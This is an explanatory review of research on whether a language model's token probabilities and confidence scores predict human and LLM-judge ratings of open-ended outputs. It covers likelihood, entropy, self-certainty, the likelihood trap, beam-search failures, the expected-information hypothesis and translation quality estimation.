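# Whether a language model's confidence tracks human and LLM-judge preference in open-ended generation

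## What does it mean to compare a model's confidence with a judge's preference?

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Chatbots, translation systems and summarisers use these probabilities to write one token at a time. Because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes, researchers have long treated them as a measure of confidence, reasoning that a sentence the model gave a high probability may be good. Answers to arithmetic or quiz questions can be checked against an answer key, but there is no key for a translation, a summary, a story or a piece of advice. Many outputs can be good, so the only test is whether readers, or programs that stand in for readers, rate one above another.

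Published studies report correlations between model confidence and judge preference that range from positive to negative. Some of this disagreement is real, and some arises because studies use the same name for different measurements. To compare two results, readers need to know which model supplied the probabilities, which judges supplied the preferences, and whether the texts answered the same prompt.

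### How a text gets a probability

Write x for the prompt and y for the output, a sequence of n tokens. At position i the model produces a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the full output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product soon becomes tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead (natural logarithms throughout). The sum is the log-likelihood:

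$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Each term is zero or negative, so every extra token lowers the total or at best leaves it where it was. To remove this penalty on length, many studies divide by n, which gives the length-normalised likelihood. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

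Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) point out in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that perplexity and length-normalised likelihood always pick the same output as the most confident. The total likelihood, which is not normalised for length, can pick a different one.

Suppose output A has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Their product is 0.18, and their mean log-probability is -0.43. Output B has eight tokens, each with probability 0.8, giving a product of 0.168 and a mean log-probability of -0.22. A is more probable by the product, but B is more probable by the mean, with a perplexity of 1.25 against 1.54. Both rankings are correct, because the product gives the chance of sampling exactly that text, while the mean describes how predictable a typical token in it was. But a study that uses the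 product is partly measuring brevity, and readers may like or dislike short answers for reasons unrelated to confidence.

Both scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the text. Another family, which *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) calls distributional, uses the whole spread of probabilities at each step. The older member is entropy. For a next-token distribution p over a vocabulary of V tokens,

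$$H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j \log p_j$$

High entropy means that many continuations were live options, so studies use its negative, averaged over positions, as a confidence score. Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues proposed, is the average distance of the model's distributions from the uniform distribution U, where every token is equally likely. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

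$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log p_j$$

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula for this measure with the wrong sign. It gives the right-hand side as log V plus the mean log-probability, which is the negative of the true value, so code written from it would rank outputs in reverse order. The paper correctly describes the measure in words as growing when probability concentrates on fewer tokens.

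Entropy and self-certainty both measure a model's confidence, but they can disagree about which of two distributions is more confident. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens. One distribution puts 0.97 on a single token and 0.01 on each of the others, while a second puts 0.499 on each of two tokens and 0.001 on each of the other two. The first is nearly certain and the second is close to a coin toss, so the first has much lower entropy (0.17 against 0.71). But the second has higher self-certainty (2.42 against 2.08), which would make it the more confident one. Self-certainty averages over the vocabulary without weighting by probability, so it depends strongly on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are, and in a real vocabulary nearly all tokens are unlikely.

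There is a further difference, which Jin and colleagues set out in comparing these measures: at any given step, entropy and self-certainty do not depend on the token that the text actually contains. If the distribution puts 0.97 on one word and the text has a different word with probability 0.01, the log-probability at that step is -4.6, while the entropy stays at a confident 0.17. This matters most when a model scores a text that some other writer produced. (Researchers can also simply ask a model how sure it is of its answer, which is a different kind of measure again.)

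### Whose probability it is

The formulas don't specify which model supplies p. The writer model is the one that produced the text, and the scoring model is the one that supplies p. Papers often call the result "confidence" whether or not the two are the same model.

In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, the model that writes the response also scores it. The score measures how strongly the model's predictions favoured particular words as it wrote. Only this version can show whether a model's internal state indicates that its output is poor, but it is also the narrowest, since it applies only to what that model wrote.

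A model can also score texts it did not write, including texts written by people. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) used one open translation model, NLLB-200, to score translations by students, professional translators and many competing machine systems. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) computed the perplexity of the same set of chat answers under 56 different models. These scores measure how probable a text is under the scoring model, which may differ from how probable it was under the model that wrote it. A good but surprising line may get a low probability from the scoring model even if the model that wrote it gave it a probability close to 1. Per-token averages from two scoring models are also hard to compare directly, because models split text into tokens differently.

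*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) uses an in-between case. The model that writes the answers has had preference training, which is further training on judgments of which answer is better. The model that scores them is the base model it was trained from, which learned only to predict text. The two share most of their training, but preference training is meant to move probability from some answers to others, so the base model's probabilities don't measure the writing model's confidence.

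When the scoring model is the judge, a correlation between its verdicts and its own probabilities may show that the judge prefers predictable text. This correlation can appear even if the writer's confidence is uninformative. *Reasoning or Fluency?* deliberately computes scores with a smaller model instead of the writer, as one way to test what a confidence score depends on.

### The verdicts

The simplest way for a judge to express a preference is to rate each answer. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also collected pairwise choices, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt, picks the better one, and marks the preference as weak or strong. Pairwise choices don't require people to apply a scale consistently from one answer to the next, but they don't show whether both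 answers were bad.

Translation research has a more laborious method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Expert translators mark each error in a translation with its type and severity, and the errors are tallied to give a score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Markus Freitag and colleagues, annotators were told to mark at most five errors per segment (usually a sentence), or a single "non-translation" if the output was too garbled to analyse. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) describes a weighting in which a minor error counts for 1 point, a major error for 5, and a non-translation for 25, so a perfect translation scores zero. Good systems make few errors, so ties are common. In one English–German dataset, *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that 53% of the pairs of translations of the same segment had equal scores, mostly because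 neither translation had any errors. A model's probabilities almost never tie. Researchers who use a statistic that counts correctly ordered pairs must therefore choose how to treat tied human scores, and Deutsch and colleagues show that the usual choices can change which automatic score looks best.

An LLM judge is a language model that researchers instruct to rate a text or choose between two. Its verdict may also be computed from token probabilities. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) prompts a model for a rating and averages the digits 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. These are probabilities of a verdict given the text, which differ from the probability the same model would assign to the text itself.

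A reward model is a network that gives a text a single quality score after training on human comparisons. The usual recipe, which Tan and colleagues describe, is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The fitted r predicts what an average annotator would prefer, and it gives a single number even where annotators disagree.

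### How far people agree with one another

Human judges often disagree. Five people who compared chat answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, even after the researchers dropped a sixth person who agreed least with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements between two people, one had called a tie and the other had not. When both picked a side, they agreed fairly well. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators of a chat turn gave it the same label about a quarter of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive in 56% of cases, not much better than a coin toss.

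People do not always agree with their own earlier preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but one would expect less agreement when the answers are closer in quality. Several samples from one good model tend to differ only slightly, so people's preferences between them may be less consistent.

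This noise puts a ceiling on every correlation. Suppose each text i has a true average value τ, and each rater reports that value plus an independent error ε. The reliability of the mean of k ratings is the share of its variance that comes from the texts themselves:

$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / k}$$

Even a perfect predictor of τ correlates with the observed mean at only √R_k. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) applies this classical result to language models. If half the variance of a single rating is error, a perfect predictor's correlation is 0.71 with one rater, 0.87 with three and 0.98 with twenty-five. A confidence score whose real correlation with quality is 0.5 would have a correlation of 0.35 with one rater's ratings, and the drop would be due entirely to rating error.

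Papers often define the human limit differently, as how well one person's ratings match the group's. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) estimates this figure for many datasets. It is 0.81 for one set of English–German translations, 0.62 for news summaries and around 0.6 for two sets of dialogue responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a judge, reached 0.63 on the translations, 0.59 on the summaries and below 0.3 on the dialogues. Because the human figure describes a typical person, who makes errors, a model can exceed it, as GPT-4o did on generated recipes (0.78 against 0.65).

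Even reliable panels can measure different things, so a correlation with human judgment means little unless we know who the raters were. Narayanan took 1,600 summaries of news articles from SummEval, a public dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same texts on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both panels were reliable by the formula above, with ceilings between 0.85 and 0.98. Yet an LLM judge's scores correlated 0.43–0.61 with the experts and 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The panels also worked under different rules. The experts saw one another's first-round scores before the second round, which probably tightened their agreement. Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite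 pattern over a wider range of datasets, with LLM judges closer to non-experts than to experts, though the two groups had rated different material.

### Within a prompt, across prompts, across systems

Researchers usually have several systems that all answered the same list of prompts, and a confidence score and a quality score for every text. Deutsch and colleagues set out the ways to correlate such a grid. A pooled correlation throws all the texts together. A within-prompt correlation compares only outputs for one prompt and then averages over prompts. A system-level correlation first averages everything each system wrote and then compares the systems. Here are two prompts with two outputs each:

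| Prompt | Output | Mean log-probability | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | -0.2 | 7 |
| 1 | second | -0.4 | 8 |
| 2 | first | -1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | second | -1.2 | 4 |

For each prompt the less probable output is the better one, so the within-prompt correlation is -1. The pooled correlation over the four texts is +0.88 because prompt 1 is easy, and outputs for easy prompts are both more probable and better. If one system wrote the first output for each prompt and another wrote the second, the system averages are (-0.6, 5) and (-0.8, 6). The relation is negative again because both systems answered the same prompts, so the difference in difficulty cancels.

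Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. Lim and colleagues compared two model probabilities for each translation: the probability of the translation on its own (a stand-in for fluency) and the probability of the source given the translation (a stand-in for accuracy). The two correlated positively across whole collections, at 0.63 to 0.69, but mostly negatively among translations of the same source sentence. Sentence length must explain part of the pooled correlation, because the probabilities were total log-probabilities and a long sentence lowers both. Length cannot explain all of it, though, because expert ratings of accuracy and fluency in the translation-contest data showed the same reversal, with a pooled correlation of 0.39.

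Dilanni and Deutsch give the most extreme example, a decoy among the automatic scores in a 2024 translation contest. It received only the source sentence, so it gave every translation of that sentence the same score. Its within-prompt correlation with expert MQM scores was therefore exactly zero, but its pooled correlation was 0.262, higher than the 0.149 of BLEU, the long-standing measure of word overlap with a reference translation.

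System-level figures are higher than either, because averaging over hundreds of texts reduces the noise in each. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) notes that, on the same kind of data, BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 when measured by system and below 0.5 when measured by sentence. A high system-level figure is good evidence that a score can rank translation systems, but weak evidence about any single translation.

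Whether the within-prompt or the pooled correlation matters depends on the task. For choosing the best of several outputs for one prompt, only the within-prompt correlation matters, because even a high pooled correlation can come entirely from differences between prompts. Flagging outputs for a human check involves comparing texts across prompts, so the pooled correlation is the right one. Confidence that only reflects how hard the prompt is still has some use for flagging, since a hard source sentence is a fair reason to check the output.

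Research on questions with checkable answers shows that a confidence score can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated chances match the actual rates of success, and still be little help in choosing among answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a confidence score that is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because both get the same score. Their measurements on nine models came close to this. The best-calibrated of four confidence scores ranked the right answer above a wrong one to the same question in 52% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Length-normalised likelihood, the worst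 calibrated, did so in 59%.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found the same split in a score read from a model's internal activations. The score separated questions the model could answer from those it could not, and its calibration error was much smaller than that of the model's stated confidence. Among answers to the same question, the score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 65% of the time, and picking the top-scoring answer worked about as well as a majority vote.

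## Why are the most probable texts often judged poor?

If more probable text were always better, the best output for a prompt would be the most probable one, called the mode. Translation engineers long worked on roughly that assumption. They used beam search, which writes from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step (the beam size). Beam search often misses the mode. A larger beam misses it less often, but beyond some size the translations became shorter and worse.

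In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find each sentence's most probable output (the mode), which beam search can miss. Every extra token lowers the log-likelihood, so once the search has found one complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that already scores below it. This made exact search feasible for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. For 51.8% of them, the mode was the empty string, because the model gave a higher probability to stopping at once than to any particular translation. BLEU, a word-overlap score, fell from 30.3 with a beam of ten to 2.1 with exact search. The beam's higher score depended on missing the mode, which it did for 57.7% of sentences.

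Length is the most obvious possible explanation. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne also searched for the output with the best length-normalised likelihood. Exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU, against 27.2 without normalisation and 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They took the remaining gap as a sign that normalisation doesn't fix the underlying fault. But the gap is small, and beam search with the same normalisation scored 36.3, so the mode's low score on these sentences seems to have been due mostly to its length.

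The problem is worse in open-ended writing, where searching for the most probable text can produce repetition or no text at all. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search to look for a high-probability continuation. With a beam width of 32, the model named the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. With a width of 64 or more, it stopped right after the prompt. The researchers traced the loops to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase raises the probability the model gives to repeating it again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

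A search for the text with the highest total log-probability risks ending at an empty text. Length normalisation, which uses the mean log-probability per token instead, increases the risk of ending in a loop. Yoshida (2023) points out in the doctoral thesis *Making the Most of your Model* that a long string of one repeated token has an extremely high mean log-probability.

Text that is too improbable is also poor. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled directly from GPT-2's probabilities, the result was incoherent. It was less probable on average than human writing, which was in turn less probable than beam search output. The probabilities in human writing also varied far more from token to token than those in beam search output. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

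### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured quality between those two extremes of probability. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue 20-word openings for exactly 30 tokens each, and used the same model to score the probability of the continuations. They then picked 100 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Crowdworkers (146 according to the main text, 136 according to the appendix) rated their quality on a five-step scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

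Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to -58.09 and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues called the likelihood trap. Every continuation had 30 tokens, so the turning point is a mean of about -1.94 nats (natural-log units) per token, or a perplexity of about 7. Because the lengths were equal, length cannot explain the curve, and total and mean log-likelihood rank the continuations identically. In one example, the opening is about the Atlanta Falcons. A continuation with a log-likelihood of -74 reads like ordinary sports news, while one at -14 repeats the opening. After another opening, a continuation at -229 is a jumble of broken names.

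The shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact figure. Each point averages five texts, so the curve has only about twenty points. Raters in the same project also agreed only weakly on which of two continuations was better, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. It is also unclear whether the texts shared a prompt. The main text of Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) describes many pairs of openings and continuations, but a caption in the published version describes 100 sentences generated for a given context. If there were many openings, the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between outputs, as a pooled correlation does.

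For one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of samples lay beyond the turning point, so ordinary sampling would rarely reach it. For some other prompts, nearly half of them did. Those prompts probably have more predictable continuations, so a good text can be more probable without being a copy or a loop.

Below the turning point, quality rose with probability. In the main experiment, which had nearly 10,000 samples and over 38,000 paired ratings, text sampled directly from the model's probabilities was rated lowest. Ratings generally improved as the sampling methods concentrated on more probable tokens.

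Zhang and colleagues then used their finding to build a text generation method called selective sampling. It draws a whole continuation from the model and rejects it if its log-likelihood is above the turning point. Otherwise, it keeps the continuation with a probability that rises with its likelihood. The continuations it keeps should be concentrated near the likelihood where ratings peak, but raters liked them less than the output of any of the usual samplers. One reason was that the method used the same turning point for every prompt. For prompts where nearly half the samples were above it, the method rejected those samples and kept worse ones.

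The other reason, which matters more for using confidence as a measure of quality, is that two texts can have the same total log-likelihood and differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues paired texts with equal log-likelihoods, one sampled directly and one produced by an ordinary sampler. Raters clearly preferred the text from temperature sampling at 0.7, a setting that shifts probability towards the likelier tokens at every step. The difference was less clear for the other samplers. Equal totals can hide a very unlikely token. Thirty tokens at -1.94 each add up to about -58, but so do 29 tokens at -1.59 and a single token at -12. That last token has a probability of about 6 in a million and may be the word that ruins the sentence. The average rating at a given likelihood hides such differences, so a generator that targets only the best-rated likelihood can still pick bad texts.

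### The expected information hypothesis

Why might quality peak before probability does? Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an answer from information theory, where the information in a text is its negative log-likelihood:

$$I(y) = -\log q(y \mid x)$$

Here q is the model, x is the prompt and y is the text. The less predictable a text is, the more information it carries. The entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts, H(q), is the average information over all the texts the model might produce for x.

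A coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates how the most probable sequence can be atypical. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but nobody would expect to see it. It carries 51 nats of information, while the average sequence carries 67, with a standard deviation of only 2. Nearly every sequence that occurs has about 60 heads, so its information is close to the average.

The expected information hypothesis applies this to language. People who want to communicate efficiently and be understood should produce text with roughly the average amount of information, and readers should expect the same. Text perceived as human-like should then satisfy

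$$H(q) - \varepsilon \le I(y) \le H(q) + \varepsilon$$

for some small ε, provided that the model approximates human language well. Text with less information would seem dull, and text with more would be hard to follow.

To test this, Meister and colleagues used GPT-2 trained further on stories and BART, another language model, trained further on news summaries. The entropy cannot be computed exactly, so for each input they drew 100 samples and averaged their information:

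$$\hat{H}(q) = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{m=1}^{100} -\log q\left(y^{(m)} \mid x\right)$$

Five annotators rated stories and summaries generated with a range of methods, including beam search, greedy search (always taking the most probable token) and several kinds of sampling. They rated 200 examples per method and task from 0 to 7, scoring stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy.

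Human-written texts and the top-rated model outputs clustered around the estimated entropy. The worst-rated outputs tended to carry much less information, which means they were too probable. This was also true when information was divided by length. Meister and colleagues then tested the stories formally, using an interval that extended ε on either side of the estimated entropy, with ε set to one standard deviation of the samples' information. For each prompt, the human story and the three best-rated stories fell inside this interval more often than the model's ordinary samples did (paired t-test, significant at the 0.01 level). In a second t-test, texts inside the interval had a higher mean rating than texts outside it (p < 0.001).

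This evidence only partly supports the hypothesis. Fluency and naturalness measure whether a story sounds human, and a dull story can sound human. Many of the model's own samples also fall near the entropy, since the entropy is their average information. If their information followed a bell curve, about two thirds would lie within one standard deviation. Yet Zhang's raters ranked such samples last. The first t-test partly addresses this problem, because good texts fell inside the interval more often than ordinary samples did. But nearness to the entropy cannot be sufficient for quality, because so many poor samples are also near it.

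Fewer than 5% of the rated texts fell below the interval in probability, because nearly all the methods favour probable text. The comparison of texts inside and outside the interval was therefore mostly between ordinary and very probable text, and any theory that very probable text is bad would predict the same result.

Zhang's curve raises doubt about whether the peak lies near the information of an average sample, as the hypothesis predicts. In Zhang's histogram, more than 99% of samples were less probable than the turning point, so for that prompt raters would have liked text far more predictable than average. The two studies differ in task, training and text length, so this does not refute the hypothesis.

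Yoshida's thesis explains why the peak might shift. If someone adds typing errors at random to perfect texts, a typical text contains the average number of errors, while the most probable text contains none as long as errors are rare enough. A typing error and an original idea both carry a lot of information, and likelihood alone cannot distinguish them.

#### From whole texts to single words

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, apply the idea to each word instead of the whole text. At step i, the information in the next token should be close to the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, $H_i$:

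$$\left| -\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - H_i \right| < \varepsilon$$

This rules out text in which one absurd word appears among very predictable ones. The sampler sorts tokens by how far their surprisal (negative log probability) is from the entropy, keeps the nearest until together they hold a chosen share of the probability, and samples from those. It can exclude the most probable token. Suppose one token has probability 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 3.13 nats, and the surprisal is 0.92 nats for the most probable token and 4.61 for each of the others. The others are nearer to the entropy, so a sampler set to keep half of the probability keeps fifty of them and drops the most probable token.

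This made little difference to the quality ratings. On a scale of 1 to 5, stories from the best setting averaged 4.15, against 4.09 to 4.13 for the other samplers and 4.12 for human stories, with standard errors of 0.02. The summary results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Beam search had the highest mean rating, 4.35, against 4.32 for locally typical sampling and 4.31 for human summaries, with standard errors of 0.03. The beam-search summaries had a perplexity of 1.39 under the model that wrote them, compared with 10.29 for the human summaries. Raters therefore did not mark down text that was far more predictable than human writing, at least where the source article tightly limited what a good summary could contain.

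### How a bad text becomes the most probable one

The hypothesis describes which texts readers like, but it does not explain why a model trained on human writing would give an empty output the highest probability. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which in their view failed to account for whether a translation conveys the source. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed the problem to searching for the most probable translation. They found that samples from translation models reproduce various statistics of real translations well, whereas beam-search output departs from them. They argued that the most probable translations account for so little of the total probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary".

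Flawed training data can also make the most probable texts poor. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that replacing 1% of the training translations with untranslated copies of the source lowered BLEU by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. In a similar experiment, *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that when about 10% of training examples were copies, about 50% of beam-search outputs were copies. With minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many samples and picks the one most similar to the rest, fewer than 10% of outputs were copies.

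Why does beam search magnify a small fault? Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfect model can have a terrible mode. Suppose a prompt has N equally likely good answers, and a share ε of training examples has one of M bad outputs instead, also equally likely. A model that learns this distribution exactly gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output ε/M. A bad output becomes the mode when

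$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \varepsilon > \frac{M}{N+M}$$

A model's most probable output can be bad even when nearly all its training data is good, because the probability of good writing is divided among many versions, each of which can be less likely than a single bad output such as an empty page. Suppose there are ten possible bad outputs, and that probability is spread evenly within the good group and within the bad group. If a short sentence has 20 good translations, more than a third of the data would have to be bad for a bad output to be the most probable. If a scientific paper has 2<sup>100</sup> possible good abstracts, that threshold falls to about 8 × 10<sup>-30</sup>. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would produce a good abstract practically every time it was sampled, but its single most probable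 output would still be bad.

Real data contain enough noise that an empty translation can be the most probable one. In Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament translations, Yoshida found that 0.39% of German passages, or about one in 256, were paired with an empty English text. Eight free choices between two equally good options produce 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, equally probable translations, so if a passage involves more than eight such choices, each full translation is less probable than the empty one. Developers can filter out empty translations, but some translations in Europarl stop after a word or two, and a model could learn from those that a text may end at any point.

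Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search for a translation model's most probable translations of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The empty string had a log-probability of -7.91, about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", which is a good translation despite its log-probability of -9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. The search was too slow for outputs longer than 12 tokens. Up to that length, the most probable translations and story endings of a fixed length were nearly always fluent, provided that the length left room for a full sentence. This is evidence against the view that a model's most probable outputs are arbitrary. In these models, sensible text seems to lie just below the bad mode in probability.

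In the translation model that Yoshida and colleagues tested, the most probable output was more often empty for longer source sentences, even though the probability of an empty output fell slightly as sentences grew longer. Longer sentences have many more good translations, so the probability of each one falls faster than the probability of an empty output.

Model error may still be part of the cause. Yoshida also trained GPT-2 to write the last sentence of five-sentence stories, and the model's most probable ending was empty for 28.7% of them. Yoshida attributes these empty endings to model error because the training stories were much cleaner than translation data.

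Errors that vary from text to text can explain the rising side of Zhang's curve, where quality increases with likelihood. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. The average sample has ten mistakes, while the most probable story has none. (The chance of an error-free sample is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, about 1 in 38,000. They give 10<sup>-100</sup>, which is the chance of an error in every word.) Varied errors like these lower the quality of improbable texts, while a few stock failures are concentrated among the most probable ones, so a model with both kinds of noise would show quality rising with likelihood and then falling.

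### Does the trap persist in newer models?

Yoshida and colleagues used the same exact-search method on LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two 2023 models made by training LLaMA to follow instructions. Across 1,000 prompts, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Instruction training made this failure much rarer, but others remained. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's most probable output was a tag meaning "no output", which appears only 28 times in its 52,000 training examples. Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt.

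The failures depended on how open-ended the request was. When Alpaca was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its most probable answer was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. Its most probable answer to a request for a short paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University was an empty response. Such a paragraph would have been shorter than the preamble excerpt, but it could be written in far more ways, so each version was less probable.

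None of these studies tests a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether current assistants have the same problem. Some assistants have much narrower distributions than base models. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a haiku 20 times in July 2023, 17 of the poems contained the word "whispers". If a model concentrates its probability on a few acceptable answers, its most probable text is more likely to be one of them, and Yoshida suggests that searching for that text might work well on such models. But assistants have learned stock refusals, which vary little in wording. Even if a model refuses a request only 1% of the time, a refusal could be more probable than any single version of the answer, because the answer's probability is spread over many wordings.

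## Does a translation model's probability predict the quality of its translations?

A model's single most probable output is an extreme case, so for everyday use it matters more whether the more probable of its ordinary outputs tend to be better. Translation is the open-ended task where probability is most likely to track quality in this way, because the source text limits what a good output can say. Two good translations of a sentence have far more in common than two good stories with the same opening. Professional translators have also rated tens of thousands of machine translations, so researchers can compare the probabilities with expert ratings.

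Translators still have a lot of freedom in how they word a sentence. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* reports that one short sentence appears almost 800 times in an English–French training set, with 36 different translations. When the researchers drew 10,000 samples per sentence from an English–French model, the samples covered only 24.9% of the model's probability on average. Part of that spread is the model's error, because two samples overlapped less with each other (28.6 BLEU) than two human translations did (44.5). But a translation can also have a low probability because there are many other good ways to translate the sentence. Some newer confidence measures try to correct for this.

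### The beam search curse

Koehn and Knowles reported in 2017 that translations get worse with very wide beams, a problem called the beam search curse. The limiting case is exact search, which can return an empty translation. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) lists two explanations from earlier work: models normalise their probabilities one token at a time, and those probabilities are poorly calibrated.

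*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* traces much of the drop in quality at wide beams to faulty training data. In two standard datasets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the translations were mostly copies of the source sentence. The English–French model gave a low probability to starting a copy, but after about three copied tokens it gave a very high probability to each one that followed. A narrow beam discards the copy at its unlikely first word. A wide beam keeps it, and the copy's total probability then barely falls, while a real translation's falls with every word. Copies made up 2.6% of outputs when the search kept one candidate and 3.5% when it kept twenty. With a model trained on a small, clean dataset, BLEU rose as the beam widened, so better data can weaken the problem.

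The same researchers also sampled up to 10,000 translations of each source sentence and kept the most probable one. As the number of samples grew, the BLEU score of the chosen translation eventually fell. In plots for four sentences, samples with high BLEU also had high probability, but samples with low BLEU could have almost any probability.

BLEU is a weak substitute for human judgment, though. One group of probable samples with low BLEU were valid French translations that used a synonym with a different grammatical gender, which changed the endings of later words and reduced the overlap with the reference. Three professional translators compared the English–French model's beam-search output with human translations. They preferred the model's version in 46.4% of cases and the human one in 42.0%. Yet the model gave human translations much lower probabilities on average than its own, so a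 large difference in probability between human and model translations does not necessarily mean a difference in quality.

### Probability as a quality estimate

Quality estimation means predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation. Developers usually train a separate network on human ratings to do this. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested whether the translation model's own probabilities could predict quality instead. They translated Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs, using beam search to produce one translation per sentence. Six professional translators rated each test translation from 0 to 100. The researchers then correlated the average rating with the translation model's length-normalised likelihood, over about 1,000 sentences per pair.

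The table reports Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It also gives the range that holds the middle half of the human ratings, and the correlations for two alternatives to the model's probability. One averages the likelihood over 30 altered copies of the model, and the other is a neural network trained on 7,000 rated translations per language pair.

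| Languages | Middle half of ratings | Likelihood | Averaged likelihood | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 80.7–92.7 | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.273 |
| English–Chinese | 58.7–79.0 | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.371 |
| Romanian–English | 50.1–92.3 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.763 |
| Estonian–English | 40.5–89.3 | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| Sinhala–English | 26.0–77.7 | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.473 |
| Nepali–English | 23.3–49.0 | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.546 |

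Plain likelihood did well for a method that needs no extra training, beating an older type of trained estimator (not in the table) in five of the six language pairs.

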